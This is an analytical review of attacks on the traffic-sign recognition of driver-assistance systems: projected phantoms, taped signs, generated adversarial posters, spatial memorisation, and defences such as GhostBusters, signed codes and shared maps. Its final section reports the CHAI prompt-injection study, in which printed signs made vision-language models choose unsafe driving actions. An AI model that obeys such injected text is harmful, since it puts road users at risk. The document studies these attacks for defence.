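The outdoor results also suggest that at 30 metres the detectors were responding to fairly coarse patterns, though not necessarily ones a person would name. With the camera assumed earlier, a 60 cm poster at that distance is only about 20 pixels across. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features work only when fine detail lines up precisely with the spatial structure of the image. Printing, distance and a moving camera should disturb that alignment, yet DiffSign posters still worked at 30 metres.

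*Natural Jammers* also finds that non-robust features mislead a standard model on a substantial fraction of ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful at all, since if they were, a network should be able to learn well from them alone. A generator that reproduces them would therefore not necessarily make its pictures more convincing to a detector.

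Both explanations can be true of the same picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled within a network, so a faint pattern and a visible octagon may contribute to the same internal response. Sato and colleagues accept that their tests don't establish the cause, and Ma and colleagues say the reasons DiffSign works across detectors are poorly understood.

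Some of the successful pictures are weak evidence that detectors disregard colour, whichever explanation is right. DiffSign's speed-limit attack succeeded 82.5% of the time when it started from a picture of a genuine sign, but only 14.6% when it started from a description alone. Pictures made from a genuine sign may well keep its red ring. In the street scenes that Xing and colleagues used, pictures with changed colour succeeded only 16–23% of the time on average, compared with 40–50% for pictures with changed text, so the detectors there seem to have relied more on colour than on text.

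The trials with the Mobileye device avoid the problem of hidden patterns because the team at Ben-Gurion University recoloured ordinary signs and used no image generator. For stop signs, researchers could separate the effect of hidden patterns from neglect of colour by drawing a plain blue octagon with STOP on it and comparing it with a generated one of the same size and brightness. If a detector accepted the generated sign and rejected the drawn one, neglect of colour could not fully explain the result.

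## Whether accepting such signs is a flaw, and what it does to a car

In 2019 the Ben-Gurion team told Mobileye and Tesla that their systems accepted phantoms. Mobileye denied that this was a flaw, and Tesla declined to comment. The team's case rests on three premises:

- A competent driver would reject the sign.
- The driver-assistance system accepts it.
- Accepting it can cause harm.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that accepting such signs is a security flaw, though not a programming error. On their project page, they write that phantoms "are definitely not bugs" of the kind that a programmer can easily patch. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, they also said that phantoms were not security vulnerabilities but reflected a fundamental flaw in models that nobody had trained to tell real objects from fake ones.

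So both sides seem to accept that the software works as its makers intended, but they disagree about whether that is good enough. In computer security, a weakness usually matters if an attacker can use it to do damage, even if no programmer made a mistake. Whether accepting such signs is a flaw therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can use them to do damage.

### Mobileye's definition of spoofing

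Mobileye's fullest reply appears in *Signs from above*, a 2019 Ars Technica report whose writer joined a conference call with senior executives. They limited "spoofing" to inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. By that definition, a sign projected onto a building isn't spoofing, because people can tell that it is a projection. The executives considered the camera correct to accept the sign, since it had seen an image of a road sign. They added that the same standard of image recognition would be enough for semi-autonomous cars, where other inputs, such as GPS, could counteract false images.

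Mobileye's reply is best known as "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", but this may not be the company's wording. Threatpost attributes the words to Mobileye, as reported by the researchers. Almost the same words appear in the earlier Ars Technica report as the writer's own summary of the call.

The reply rests on a reasonable argument. Anybody can put a counterfeit metal sign on a post and fool both drivers and cameras, so no camera can guarantee that a sign is official. A sign reader also has to accept electronic signs and temporary signs at roadworks. A sharp, correctly coloured sign projected onto a wall differs little from a counterfeit.

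However, the more obvious a fake is to people, the less it counts as spoofing under this definition, even though a driver would expect the system to reject an obvious fake. Ars Technica objects that the camera accepted a sign that no human driver would. This is plausible for a 90 km/h limit on a narrow university street, but the team didn't test this on drivers, and some might well slow down for a clear 30 km/h sign on a wall.

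The argument about GPS is weaker than it sounds. GPS gives only the car's position, so the car also needs a map of speed limits. Suppose the map gives a limit of 50 and the camera reads 30. At roadworks the camera is probably right, but if it has read a lottery advertisement on a bus, the map is right. The conflict is the same in both cases, so the car needs other evidence to decide which input to trust. In the British road tests by McLachlan and colleagues, the camera's reading overrode the correct limit from the map.

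Some cars may not check the camera's reading against anything else. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition in the United States and found no evidence for 12 of them that the system combines the camera with other sources. However, manuals may leave out such details, and many European cars with speed assistance do use maps.

### A strip of tape on a 35 sign

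Mobileye replied differently to a test that the security company McAfee published in 2020. McAfee's researchers used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. They began with four stickers on a 35 mph sign, designed to fool their own classifier, and then removed stickers to see when the error would stop. One strip of black tape about 2 inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car display 85.

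The test shows that a misread limit can change a car's speed, but it gives no evidence about colour or surroundings because the tape altered a genuine sign. When the driver engaged cruise control, the car accelerated towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but in McAfee's account the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

The car also seemed to accelerate only if it had the first version of the cruise control and the driver tapped the control's lever twice. The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance could reduce the danger.

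Mobileye replied that such a change can fool human drivers too, according to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test* (Beene, 2020). The company said that it had designed the system to assist a driver, and that autonomous vehicles would use crowdsourced maps and other data as well as cameras.

McAfee's evidence doesn't show whether people would misread the sign. Many who saw it didn't realise anybody had altered it, but they could have read either 35 or 85 without noticing the tape, and neither company reports asking them which number they saw. Hardly any American road has a limit of 85, so even a driver who misread the digit would probably doubt it on an ordinary street.

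McAfee reported the problem to both companies about 90 days or more before publication. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases, and the tape did not fool a 2020 car in what McAfee calls very limited testing. So Mobileye's newer cameras may resist the trick better, even though the company did not regard it as an attack.

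### Whether the lottery advertisement meets Mobileye's definition

Mobileye's two replies set different tests. The reply of 2019 dismisses a fake if people would recognise it as an attack, while the reply of 2020 excuses an error if people would make it too. Nobody has put the main examples to drivers, so the answers below are judgements:

| Input | Would people recognise an attack? | Would people read the same limit? |
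|---|---|---|
| Limit projected onto a building | Probably | Possibly |
| Tape on a 35 sign | Often not | Possibly |
| Altered lottery advertisement | Probably not | Hardly ever |

The lottery advertisement seems to count as spoofing under Mobileye's definition. Few people would suspect that someone had changed a 35 to a 30 to fool a car, and few would take the number for a speed limit. The other part of Mobileye's 2019 reply, that the camera saw an image of a road sign, doesn't fit either, because the advertisement shows lottery numbers. Mobileye replied before the advertisement test, so it was not responding to this example.

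The definition also covers some of the projections. The Mobileye device accepted signs projected for only 100 ms, which many drivers would not notice, let alone recognise as an attack.

The unaltered 50 in the same advertisement was not spoofing under any definition, because nobody had put it there to deceive a camera. But a driver who receives a false limit is no better off when it is accidental. Accepting the number is therefore a safety problem, as well as a possible security problem, whether or not it counts as spoofing.

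### Tesla's reply

Tesla questioned whether the researchers had tested its product as sold. Threatpost reports that the researchers used an experimental stop-sign function in some of their work, which they had turned on by changing the car's internal configuration. Tesla told them it could not comment on how a car behaves after such changes.

This is a fair objection to the early stop-sign trial, which the researchers left out of the first version of their paper. The objection does not apply to the projected pedestrian that made the car brake, because they say they had not altered that behaviour. It is less clear whether it applies to the later test with the video advertisement, in which a Tesla with newer hardware stopped for a stop sign on a television.

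According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged McAfee's findings about the tape and said that it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

### Missed signs and false signs

A stricter detector accepts fewer false signs but misses more genuine ones. False signs are much rarer, so missing even a small share of genuine signs can outweigh rejecting a large share of false ones.

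Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars passes 100,000 genuine signs and 100 false ones in a day. A lenient rule misses 2% of the genuine signs and accepts 60% of the false ones. A strict rule misses 4% and accepts 10%:

| Rule | Genuine signs missed | False signs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2,000 | 60 |
| Strict | 4,000 | 10 |

The strict rule blocks 50 more false signs but misses 2,000 more genuine ones, or 40 for each extra false sign it blocks. It is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a false sign does more than 40 times as much harm as missing a genuine one.

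If a device only displays speed limits, accepting a false sign probably doesn't do more than 40 times as much harm as missing a real one. A wrong icon and a missing icon are both minor errors, and the driver can still see the road. If the car brakes by itself on a motorway, a false sign could easily do more than 40 times as much harm. Mobileye's position is therefore more convincing for the level 0 device in the trials than for the semi-autonomous cars its executives also applied it to.

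The calculation also assumes that false signs stay rare. An attacker who puts one poster beside a road that 5,000 of these cars use each day raises the number of encounters with false signs from 100 to 5,100. The strict rule would then block 2,550 more false signs than the lenient rule, which exceeds the 2,000 genuine signs it loses. A rule that suits accidental errors may therefore be a bad one once somebody exploits it.

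Defences against fake signs can make a detector miss most genuine ones. Ma and colleagues tried several defences against their DiffSign pictures. One cut the attack success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another left 97% of genuine signs detectable but gave almost no protection, as the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. A stricter threshold accepts fewer fake signs but misses more genuine ones, while better evidence about a sign can reduce both errors.

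### Hiding signs from four production cars

Production cars can behave very differently from research detectors. In the largest test of this, Wang and colleagues tried to hide genuine signs from four cars of model years 2023 and 2024. They anonymised the results, but said the four cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team took patterns from three published attacks, made a version of each against each of two research detectors, and attached the printed patterns to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

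Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run and two succeeded on every run. Both successes involved the stop sign and the car that could read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for detectors that were not used to design the attacks.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, since a true success rate as high as 63% could still produce three failures. But 84 failures out of 90 runs are good evidence that these attacks don't reliably transfer to production cars.

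The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous, because the team added up the sales of all five brands on the list after testing only four cars, and assumed that every model of a brand has the same sign reader.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to spatial memorisation. To test for it, they parked each car, showed it a genuine sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign every time, even after a minute. The fourth no longer responded after 20 seconds.

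This kind of memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to add. Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, and the memory can make that figure misleading. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, for an average of 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign would fail completely, because the car stores the sign in the far half, while one meant to add a sign would always succeed, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

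The team's new measures turn this into a calculation. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the success rate fᵢ in each. The number of separate chances to store a sign is

m = d / (v · t)

where d is the distance over which the detector can normally read the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. Then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

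chance of adding a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

A car that can read a sign from 30 metres, travels at 15 metres a second and needs half a second to store the sign has four chances to store it before passing. If an attack works in 50% of frames in the far half of that distance and 80% in the near half, its average success rate is 65%. To hide a sign, the attack must work all four times, and the chance of that is 0.5² × 0.8², or 16%. To add a sign, it must work at least once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.5² × 0.2², or 99%.

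If the car needs only a quarter of a second, it has eight chances, and the probability of hiding the sign falls to about 3%. The team knows only that one second was long enough for the cars they tested, so they averaged their estimates over times from 0.05 to 1 second.

They applied the measures to Zhao's attacks, using stop signs and posters outdoors. The figures are percentages:

| Attack by Zhao and colleagues | Average over frames | Estimate for a car with memory |
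|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign, detector used in the design | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| Hide a sign, other detectors | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Add a sign, detector used in the design | 29.1 | 87.6 |
| Add a sign, other detectors | 31.7 | 64.2 |

Wang and colleagues would have judged the hiding attack stronger than the sign-adding attack if they had counted only successes in individual frames, but the order reverses when the car's memory of signs is included. The estimates for adding a sign are probably less reliable, because the formula treats each stretch as an independent chance. If a car stores a sign only after several detections in a row, scattered successes may never be enough.

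Spatial memorisation can't be the whole reason attacks failed on the production cars. The car without it resisted all six combinations the team tried on it, while both successful attacks fooled a car that had it. Some of the cars' detectors may respond differently from the research models.

The low speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. If a car can read a sign over the last 40 metres and gets one chance per second, it has about 18 chances at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time would hide it for the whole approach in 15% of cases at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. The results may therefore understate the risk on a real road, at least for cars that remember a sign once they have read it.

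### How long a false sign might last

If a billboard showed a speed limit for one second and a car with spatial memorisation stored it, the car might display the limit when it reached that place, after the billboard had changed. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues used genuine signs for the memory test. They also didn't test durations below a second, so it is unclear whether these cars would store a half-second phantom.

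The three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. This is sensible for a fixed sign, because the limit starts there. The result is harder to predict for an advertisement on a moving bus. The following car soon reaches the place where it detected the number, and it might then display the limit. Alternatively, its software might keep moving the stored location along with the bus, so that the car never passes it and never displays the limit.

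A false stop sign may do less lasting damage than a false speed limit. The car clears a stored stop sign after passing its location, but it can keep displaying a false speed limit until it detects another one.

### From a detection to a stop

A car also needs time to act on a sign. In Ma and colleagues' simulator trials, the car stopped for the DiffSign picture in 100% of runs and for the three earlier kinds of picture, one of which contained the word STOP, in 0%.

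With ten runs, the true rate for DiffSign could be as low as 74%, and the rate for each of the others could be as high as 26%. That is still a clear difference. But the study recorded only whether the car stopped, so it doesn't show how hard the car braked or whether a vehicle behind would have hit it.

The result for Zhao's patch is compatible with the estimate that a car with memory would register it in 87.6% of approaches, because a car can register a sign too late to stop for it. At 15 metres a second, stopping within 15 metres requires a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, which is close to emergency braking. Stopping within 30 metres requires half that. This fits Ma's explanation that DiffSign worked because the detector recognised it from farther away.

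A car needs less warning of a speed limit than of a stop sign, because it can change speed after passing the sign. A patch that works only at close range might therefore fail as a fake stop sign but still work as a fake speed limit.

No published trial seems to have shown a false sign causing a collision. The evidence for harm is piecemeal: one Tesla sped up after misreading a real sign, another stopped for a sign on a screen, two production cars displayed DiffSign's false signs, and simulated cars stopped. These results make harm plausible in a car that acts on what its sign detector reports, but they don't show how often it would happen.

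### Attacks outside research

In early 2020, the Ben-Gurion researchers told Threatpost that nobody had encountered a phantom attack outside research. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use such tricks before truly autonomous vehicles arrived. Robotaxis now operate in some cities, but they typically use lidar and detailed maps as well as cameras, which should make them harder to fool with a picture.

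*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that shows changing patterns in near-infrared light. An attacker could trigger a pattern remotely and switch it off again. The researchers tested the device outside the laboratory on two kinds of sign and 12 research models, at distances of up to 20 metres, and report high success rates.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that four ordinary classifiers were correct in only 6 of 16 photographs of a 35 sign with two printed bars on it. The camera was at most 4.58 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. Both studies tested research models and altered how a machine reads a genuine sign, so neither shows that criminals are using false signs against cars.

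Such attacks would be hard to count if they occurred. A driver whose car brakes for no visible reason may blame the software, and a projection leaves nothing at the roadside for an investigator to find.

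## Defences that check colour, surroundings and depth

Most proposed defences leave the sign detector unchanged and add a second check on the signs it detects. The Ben-Gurion team built one such check, GhostBusters, after its trials with phantoms. GhostBusters uses only the camera image, because the team had found that a car may brake for something its camera detects even when its other sensors detect nothing.

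### Four small networks and a fifth

The team compared hundreds of phantoms with pictures of real objects and noted seven things that can give a phantom away: size, viewing angle, focus, surroundings, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. When the detector reports a sign, the software cuts the sign and the area around it out of the frame, then prepares a different picture for each of four small networks:

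| Network | What it receives | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | Whether a sign would plausibly stand there |
| Surface | The sign alone, in full colour | Whether the surface is realistic, or looks like leaves or bricks |
| Light | The highest of the three colour values at each pixel | Whether the sign is unusually bright |
| Depth | The movement of each point between frames | Whether the sign's apparent depth is realistic |

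The depth network needs some explanation, since a single camera doesn't measure distance. When a car drives forward by Δ metres, a point Z metres away that appears r pixels from the centre of the picture moves outwards by about

shift = r × Δ / Z

At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the distance the car travels between frames, Δ, is about 0.46 metres. A sign 20 metres away and 200 pixels from the centre of the image moves by nearly 5 pixels per frame, while trees that appear next to it but are 60 metres away move by about 1.5. A sign projected onto a wall moves with the wall, so their movement does not distinguish them.

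A fifth network takes the inner activations of the other four, which carry more detail than their verdicts, and classifies the sign as real or fake. The team preferred this to one large network because projected signs glow, and a single network might learn to rely almost entirely on brightness. The four networks do seem to use different evidence, since at least one gave a different verdict from the others on 90% of the samples.

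The researchers drove through city streets at night with a dashboard camera to record real signs, then drove past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. This gave 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. The context network had its own set of 20,658 road pictures with the centre masked out, covering a sign in some and ordinary road scene in the others.

GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any genuine signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. When the team added GhostBusters to seven research detectors, the phantoms' average success rate fell from about 90% to under 1%.

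The test produced no false alarms partly because the team set the threshold at the point where no genuine sign failed. If about half the test images showed genuine signs, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.12%, or one sign in 850, could still have produced none. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. If both sets included the same nine surfaces, or neighbouring frames from the same drives, the 99.4% figure may be too high for a wall that was not in the training images.

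The check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign, a small part of the 33 milliseconds between frames. The team measured this on a desktop graphics card with batches of 500 signs, so a car's computer checking one sign at a time might be slower. But the whole system has only about a million adjustable weights, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters can try to design a phantom that fools it. The researchers tried eight published attack methods with full access to the networks, and the four networks combined were much more accurate under attack than any one alone. An attacker with a projector also has little control over some of the clues. A rough wall distorts the projected image whatever the attacker does, and a smooth wall is harder to find where a sign would stand.

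### Why a printed advertisement is harder to catch

A projected sign supplies its own light and is often too bright. A printed sign reflects light from its surroundings, as a real sign does, so it lacks the excess brightness that a single network would have learned to detect first. Paper on a flat panel also has none of the leaves or bricks that reveal a projection to the surface network.

A printed number may be detectable at night because it should look too dark. Genuine signs have a retroreflective coating that sends headlight beams back towards the car, and ordinary print does not. However, the light network was trained on phantoms that were too bright, so it might not flag a number that is too dark.

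The remaining clues, surroundings and movement, are both promising for rejecting an advertisement on the back of a bus, because few signs stand in the middle of a lane. But the context network learned about bad locations from random pieces of road scenes, which are mostly easy cases such as sky or tarmac, and a poster on a roadside pole would be much harder.

The team did not test any of this. All the phantoms in its data were projections, so the 99.4% applies to projected signs at night. When Nassi and colleagues later discussed defences against the lottery advertisement, they did not include GhostBusters.

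For a number on a moving vehicle, it might be enough to use a simpler check of how fast the number grows in the picture. A car approaches a fixed sign at the car's own speed. At 50 km/h, a sign 40 metres away is 26 metres away a second later and looks about one and a half times as wide. A lottery number on a bus that the car is following stays the same size. The tracker built by Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm already estimates how fast each sign grows, but uses this to follow the sign from frame to frame. The check would also reject a temporary limit on a slow-moving roadworks lorry, and it would accept a poster on a wall.

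### What a colour check would cost

GhostBusters does not directly check whether a sign has the right colours. The light network cannot, because it keeps only the highest of the three colour values at each pixel. A red border with values of 180, 40 and 40 and a green one with 40, 180 and 40 both become 180. The surface network receives full colour and could learn which colours are normal, but the team trained it to recognise projections and reports no trial with miscoloured signs.

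A car in a Convention country could apply a simple colour rule and reject any speed limit without a red border, because the Convention requires one even on electronic displays. The rule would also reject some genuine signs, since fading, street lamps or a low sun can stop a red border from looking red in a camera image. While false signs stay rare, rejecting even 2% of genuine limits to block them would be hard to justify. Taking more frames would help with glare but not with fading.

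A more lenient rule would reject a border only if it is clearly some other colour. Red paint fades towards pink or grey and not towards green, so worn signs would mostly pass. The two rules would probably treat typical cases like this:

| Object | Border must be red | Border must not be clearly another colour |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh European limit sign | Accept | Accept |
| Badly faded limit sign | Reject | Accept |
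| American limit sign, black on white | Reject | Accept |
| Advertised number in a green ring | Reject | Reject |
| Advertised number in a grey ring | Reject | Accept |
| Speed sticker with a red ring on a lorry | Accept | Accept |

The lenient rule avoids most of the drawback, but an attacker can evade it by printing the false sign in grey. Neither rule catches the lorry sticker or a stop sign pictured in its true colours on a billboard. A colour check therefore mainly makes it harder to disguise a false sign as part of an advertisement.

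Electronic signs complicate a colour check because their lamps pulse too quickly for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch the red ring while it is dark. Software would have to combine several frames to establish that the ring is missing. Software also cannot add a colour check to a car whose camera records only brightness.

Detectors in general do worse on foreign signs. When Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on signs from 14 European countries and ran it on their own collection from more than 60, its average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.38, although the cameras and lidar were the same. Training on the wider collection raised it to 0.65. Colour is only one of the differences between countries, but the drop suggests that fixed rules about how a sign should look are risky, and a colour rule would at least have to change from country to country.

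### Codes that prove a sign is genuine

Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University also proposed changing the signs. In *MobilBye*, they suggest printing a QR code on each one, containing the type of sign, its coordinates and a digital signature. The road authority would create the signature with a secret key, and any car could verify it with a public one. An attacker without the secret key could not produce a valid code for a new sign.

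The attacker could still photograph a valid code and reprint it somewhere else. The coordinates are meant to prevent this, since the car can compare them with its own position. The team points out that this protection fails if the attacker also feeds the car false GPS signals.

The code's size may be a bigger difficulty. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, and with the type and coordinates the message needs a code of about 37 by 37 squares. A camera needs roughly two pixels per square, or 74 across. The 752-pixel camera assumed earlier could read a code 20 cm wide only from within about 3 metres, by which time a roadside sign has probably left the camera's view. A sensor with five times as many pixels across could read it from about 14 metres.

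In their later paper on advertisements, Nassi and colleagues say that cars would ignore signs without a code. Cars would then ignore the lottery number, but also every genuine sign not yet replaced, including old signs on minor roads and temporary ones at roadworks. Until nearly all signs had codes, a car could use a valid code as extra evidence that a sign was genuine, but could not treat a missing code as proof that it was fake.

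Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, studied codes that are visible only in infrared light. Such a code could cover the whole face of the sign and include spare symbols, so that a car can still read it when part is dirty or damaged. If any two valid codes differ in at least d symbols, the car can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong symbols. A standard type of code that uses 15 symbols to carry 5 symbols of data has d = 11, so the car can correct 5 wrong symbols, a third of the total.

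An attacker could change an invisible infrared code completely without anyone noticing, whereas changes to a painted sign have to be small to escape notice. Sayin and colleagues therefore designed a detector that looks for tampering by counting errors in the code. It raises an alarm with a probability that depends on the count, and they chose the probabilities assuming that the attacker knows them. This works best against partial changes. An attacker who covers the code with a complete, valid code for another sign adds no errors, so a car would still need a signature to detect the swap.

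### Lidar and agreement between sensors

Nassi and colleagues also suggest sensors that measure depth, such as lidar. A projection has no thickness, so the lidar would measure only the wall or the leaves behind it. They accept that a solid counterfeit sign would pass this check.

Lidar is less obviously useful against a printed advertisement, because a real sign is also a flat, solid panel. If the camera mistakes a number on the back of a bus for a sign, lidar and radar would both detect a solid object in the same place. Checking only that the sensors agree would then raise the car's confidence in the false detection. The software would have to use the measurements to work out how large the object is and whether the number is only a small part of it.

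Reflection may be a better clue than shape. Lazar and colleagues use how strongly a sign reflects laser light to tell its retroreflective front from its uncoated back. A paper poster should look more like the back. In their tests, adding lidar raised the precision of recognising sign backs only from 81% to 83%, but the camera was already good at that task. They did not test false signs. An attacker could also print on reflective film, which sign makers routinely use.

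Range is another limit. At 200 metres a sign occupies about 10 by 10 pixels in their camera image, and very few laser points land on it. The average precision of their three-dimensional detector fell from 0.68 within 50 metres to 0.20 between 150 and 200 metres, even with ten lidar sweeps combined. Poor accuracy at long range matters less for a defence than for finding signs early, because a car can wait until it is closer before acting on a surprising speed limit.

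A car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Braking on the camera's evidence alone, as the Tesla did for the projected pedestrian, is defensible because ignoring a real pedestrian could kill someone. Relying on the camera alone is harder to defend for a speed limit, because the car could keep its current speed for another second and check again.

### Shared maps of signs

The third proposal from Nassi and colleagues is a shared database where cars report the signs they pass and check new ones against earlier reports. They note that it needs an internet connection, relies on reports from other drivers' cars, and is vulnerable to GPS spoofing.

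Carmakers are interested in such maps anyway, because surveying roads is expensive. In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) simulated fleets of 5 to 50 cars that report signs to a central server. When a car finds a difference from the map, the server asks every car passing through that area for its observations, groups the reports by type and position, and sends out a new map once the map is good enough. The researchers assumed that each simulated camera misses about 10% of signs, names 95% correctly and has a false-positive rate of around 2%, which they call typical performance.

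Combining reports removes false signs only if the cars make their mistakes in different places. The simulation places false detections at random, but the paper names billboards and poles as causes, and these don't move. Suppose the server adds a sign when at least three out of five cars report it. If each car independently has a 2% chance of reporting a false sign at a given spot, the chance that at least three do so is less than 1 in 10,000. If a poster fools each car 90% of the time, the chance is 99%, the same as for a genuine sign that each car detects 90% of the time.

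A shared map could therefore make a fixed poster more dangerous, because cars whose own detectors never mistook it for a sign would still receive the false limit from the server. The map should work much better against an advertisement on a bus, which different cars report in different places, and against a sign that a billboard shows for half a second once a day.

The map is also out of date at new roadworks, where the first cars to pass a sign have no earlier reports to compare it with. A car that ignored every sign missing from the map would be safe from most false signs, but it would drive through new roadworks at the old speed limit.

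### Defences tried against DiffSign

The defences proposed so far use evidence from outside the sign. Ma and colleagues used their DiffSign pictures, which detectors identify as road signs but most people do not, to test defences that check an image for tampering.

They started with five simple filters that change the whole camera image before the detector receives it: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise and two kinds of smoothing. At high strength, all except reducing brightness levels blocked some of the attacks, but none blocked enough for them to consider it practical.

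Next they tried three defences designed to find adversarial patches:

| Defence | Method | Attack success (%) | Genuine signs still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds patches and removes them | 83 | 97 |
| SAC | Software outlines suspicious areas and masks them | 58 | Not reported |
| NutNet | A generative model flags areas unlike clean images | 44 | 4 |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded against YOLOv5 82.2% of the time. If the researchers also used YOLOv5 to test NAPGuard, then NAPGuard gave no protection. Ma and colleagues explain that DiffSign pictures resemble ordinary images so closely that these defences tend to mask both the attack and the genuine sign, or neither.

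The last defence, ContraNet, checks whether a picture's meaning fits the label the model gave it. It caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even some whose text people might not be able to read. The paper gives no rates for this test.

Based on this result, Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to text. An attacker would then have to include a legible STOP, which people would recognise. This seems sensible for stop signs, but it would not help against the lottery advertisement, whose text is a legible 30.

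None of these defences checks whether the poster is in a plausible place for a sign. A context network like the one in GhostBusters might catch some DiffSign posters that the patch detectors miss, particularly those on vehicles or clothing, but the study did not include one.

### Vision-language models as judges of context

A person rejects the lottery number because they recognise that it is part of an advertisement. Vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words, can often recognise this too, so they are obvious candidates for checking whether a sign is genuine and applies to the car. Research from 2025 and 2026 has used them for related tasks, but no study seems to have measured how often they detect a false sign.

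Some of these defences make it harder to trick a classifier into misreading a sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* uses descriptions of signs written by a vision-language model to guide the training of an ordinary classifier. The vision-language model isn't needed on the road, so it adds no delay. The method raised accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points when shadows fell across a sign and up to 13.2 points under misleading patches of natural light. Both attacks involve real signs, which the classifier has to keep reading correctly. A classifier that reads a 30 more reliably under difficult conditions might also read it more reliably in an advertisement.

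Other work uses vision-language models to interpret signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* describes a field experiment in which a model received pictures of 34 real signs, each with a short description of the road, and wrote out the rule that applied. The researchers supplied the descriptions and had already registered the signs as genuine, so the experiment did not test whether the model could judge if a sign belonged in the scene.

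*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests applicability more directly, with a task in which a model has to match a numbered sign to the lane it governs. This would help with speed limits that apply only to an exit lane. But the task assumes that the sign governs some lane, which is false for a speed sticker on a lorry.

Lazar and colleagues give the clearest recent figures on how well a system can judge whether a sign applies to the car, using geometry instead of a language model. The stricter of the two lane rules they compared correctly classified 76% of signs as relevant or irrelevant, but it still accepted a third of the irrelevant ones.

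### Models that obey printed text

Giving a car a model that understands text creates a new way to mislead it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed written instructions that people could easily read in scenes where a vision-language model was choosing what a vehicle should do. The attack worked because the models followed the instructions regardless of who had put them there.

One of the systems was DriveLM, in which a model answers a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. The researchers ran it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, on pictures in which an unsafe choice could lead to a collision. They searched for sign wording and colours that worked across several pictures, then tested the result on new ones. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it. InternVL2.5 chose it in 51% of cases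 with the sign and 33% without it, so much of its apparent failure was ordinary error.

They also printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had another robot directly in its way. The correct decision was to stop. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model told the car to go:

| Position of the printed sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
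| No sign | 4 | 17 |
| On the robot ahead | 88 | 54 |
| Beside the route | 93 | 42 |

In its written reasoning, GPT-4o described the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then concluded from the words on the sign that it was safe to move forward. A detector that mistakes a lottery number for a speed limit has no information about lotteries, but GPT-4o had the relevant facts and gave more weight to the paper sign.

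A sign's colours could decide whether an attack worked. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another. Attacks that tried to make DriveLM proceed succeeded against GPT-4o 66% of the time when the signs had plain colours such as black and white, and 84% when the researchers also optimised the colours. With optimised colours but a poorly chosen word, the rate was 58%, so wording mattered more than colour. These models are sensitive to colour, but this does not help them identify genuine signs, since none of the colour schemes made the instruction official.

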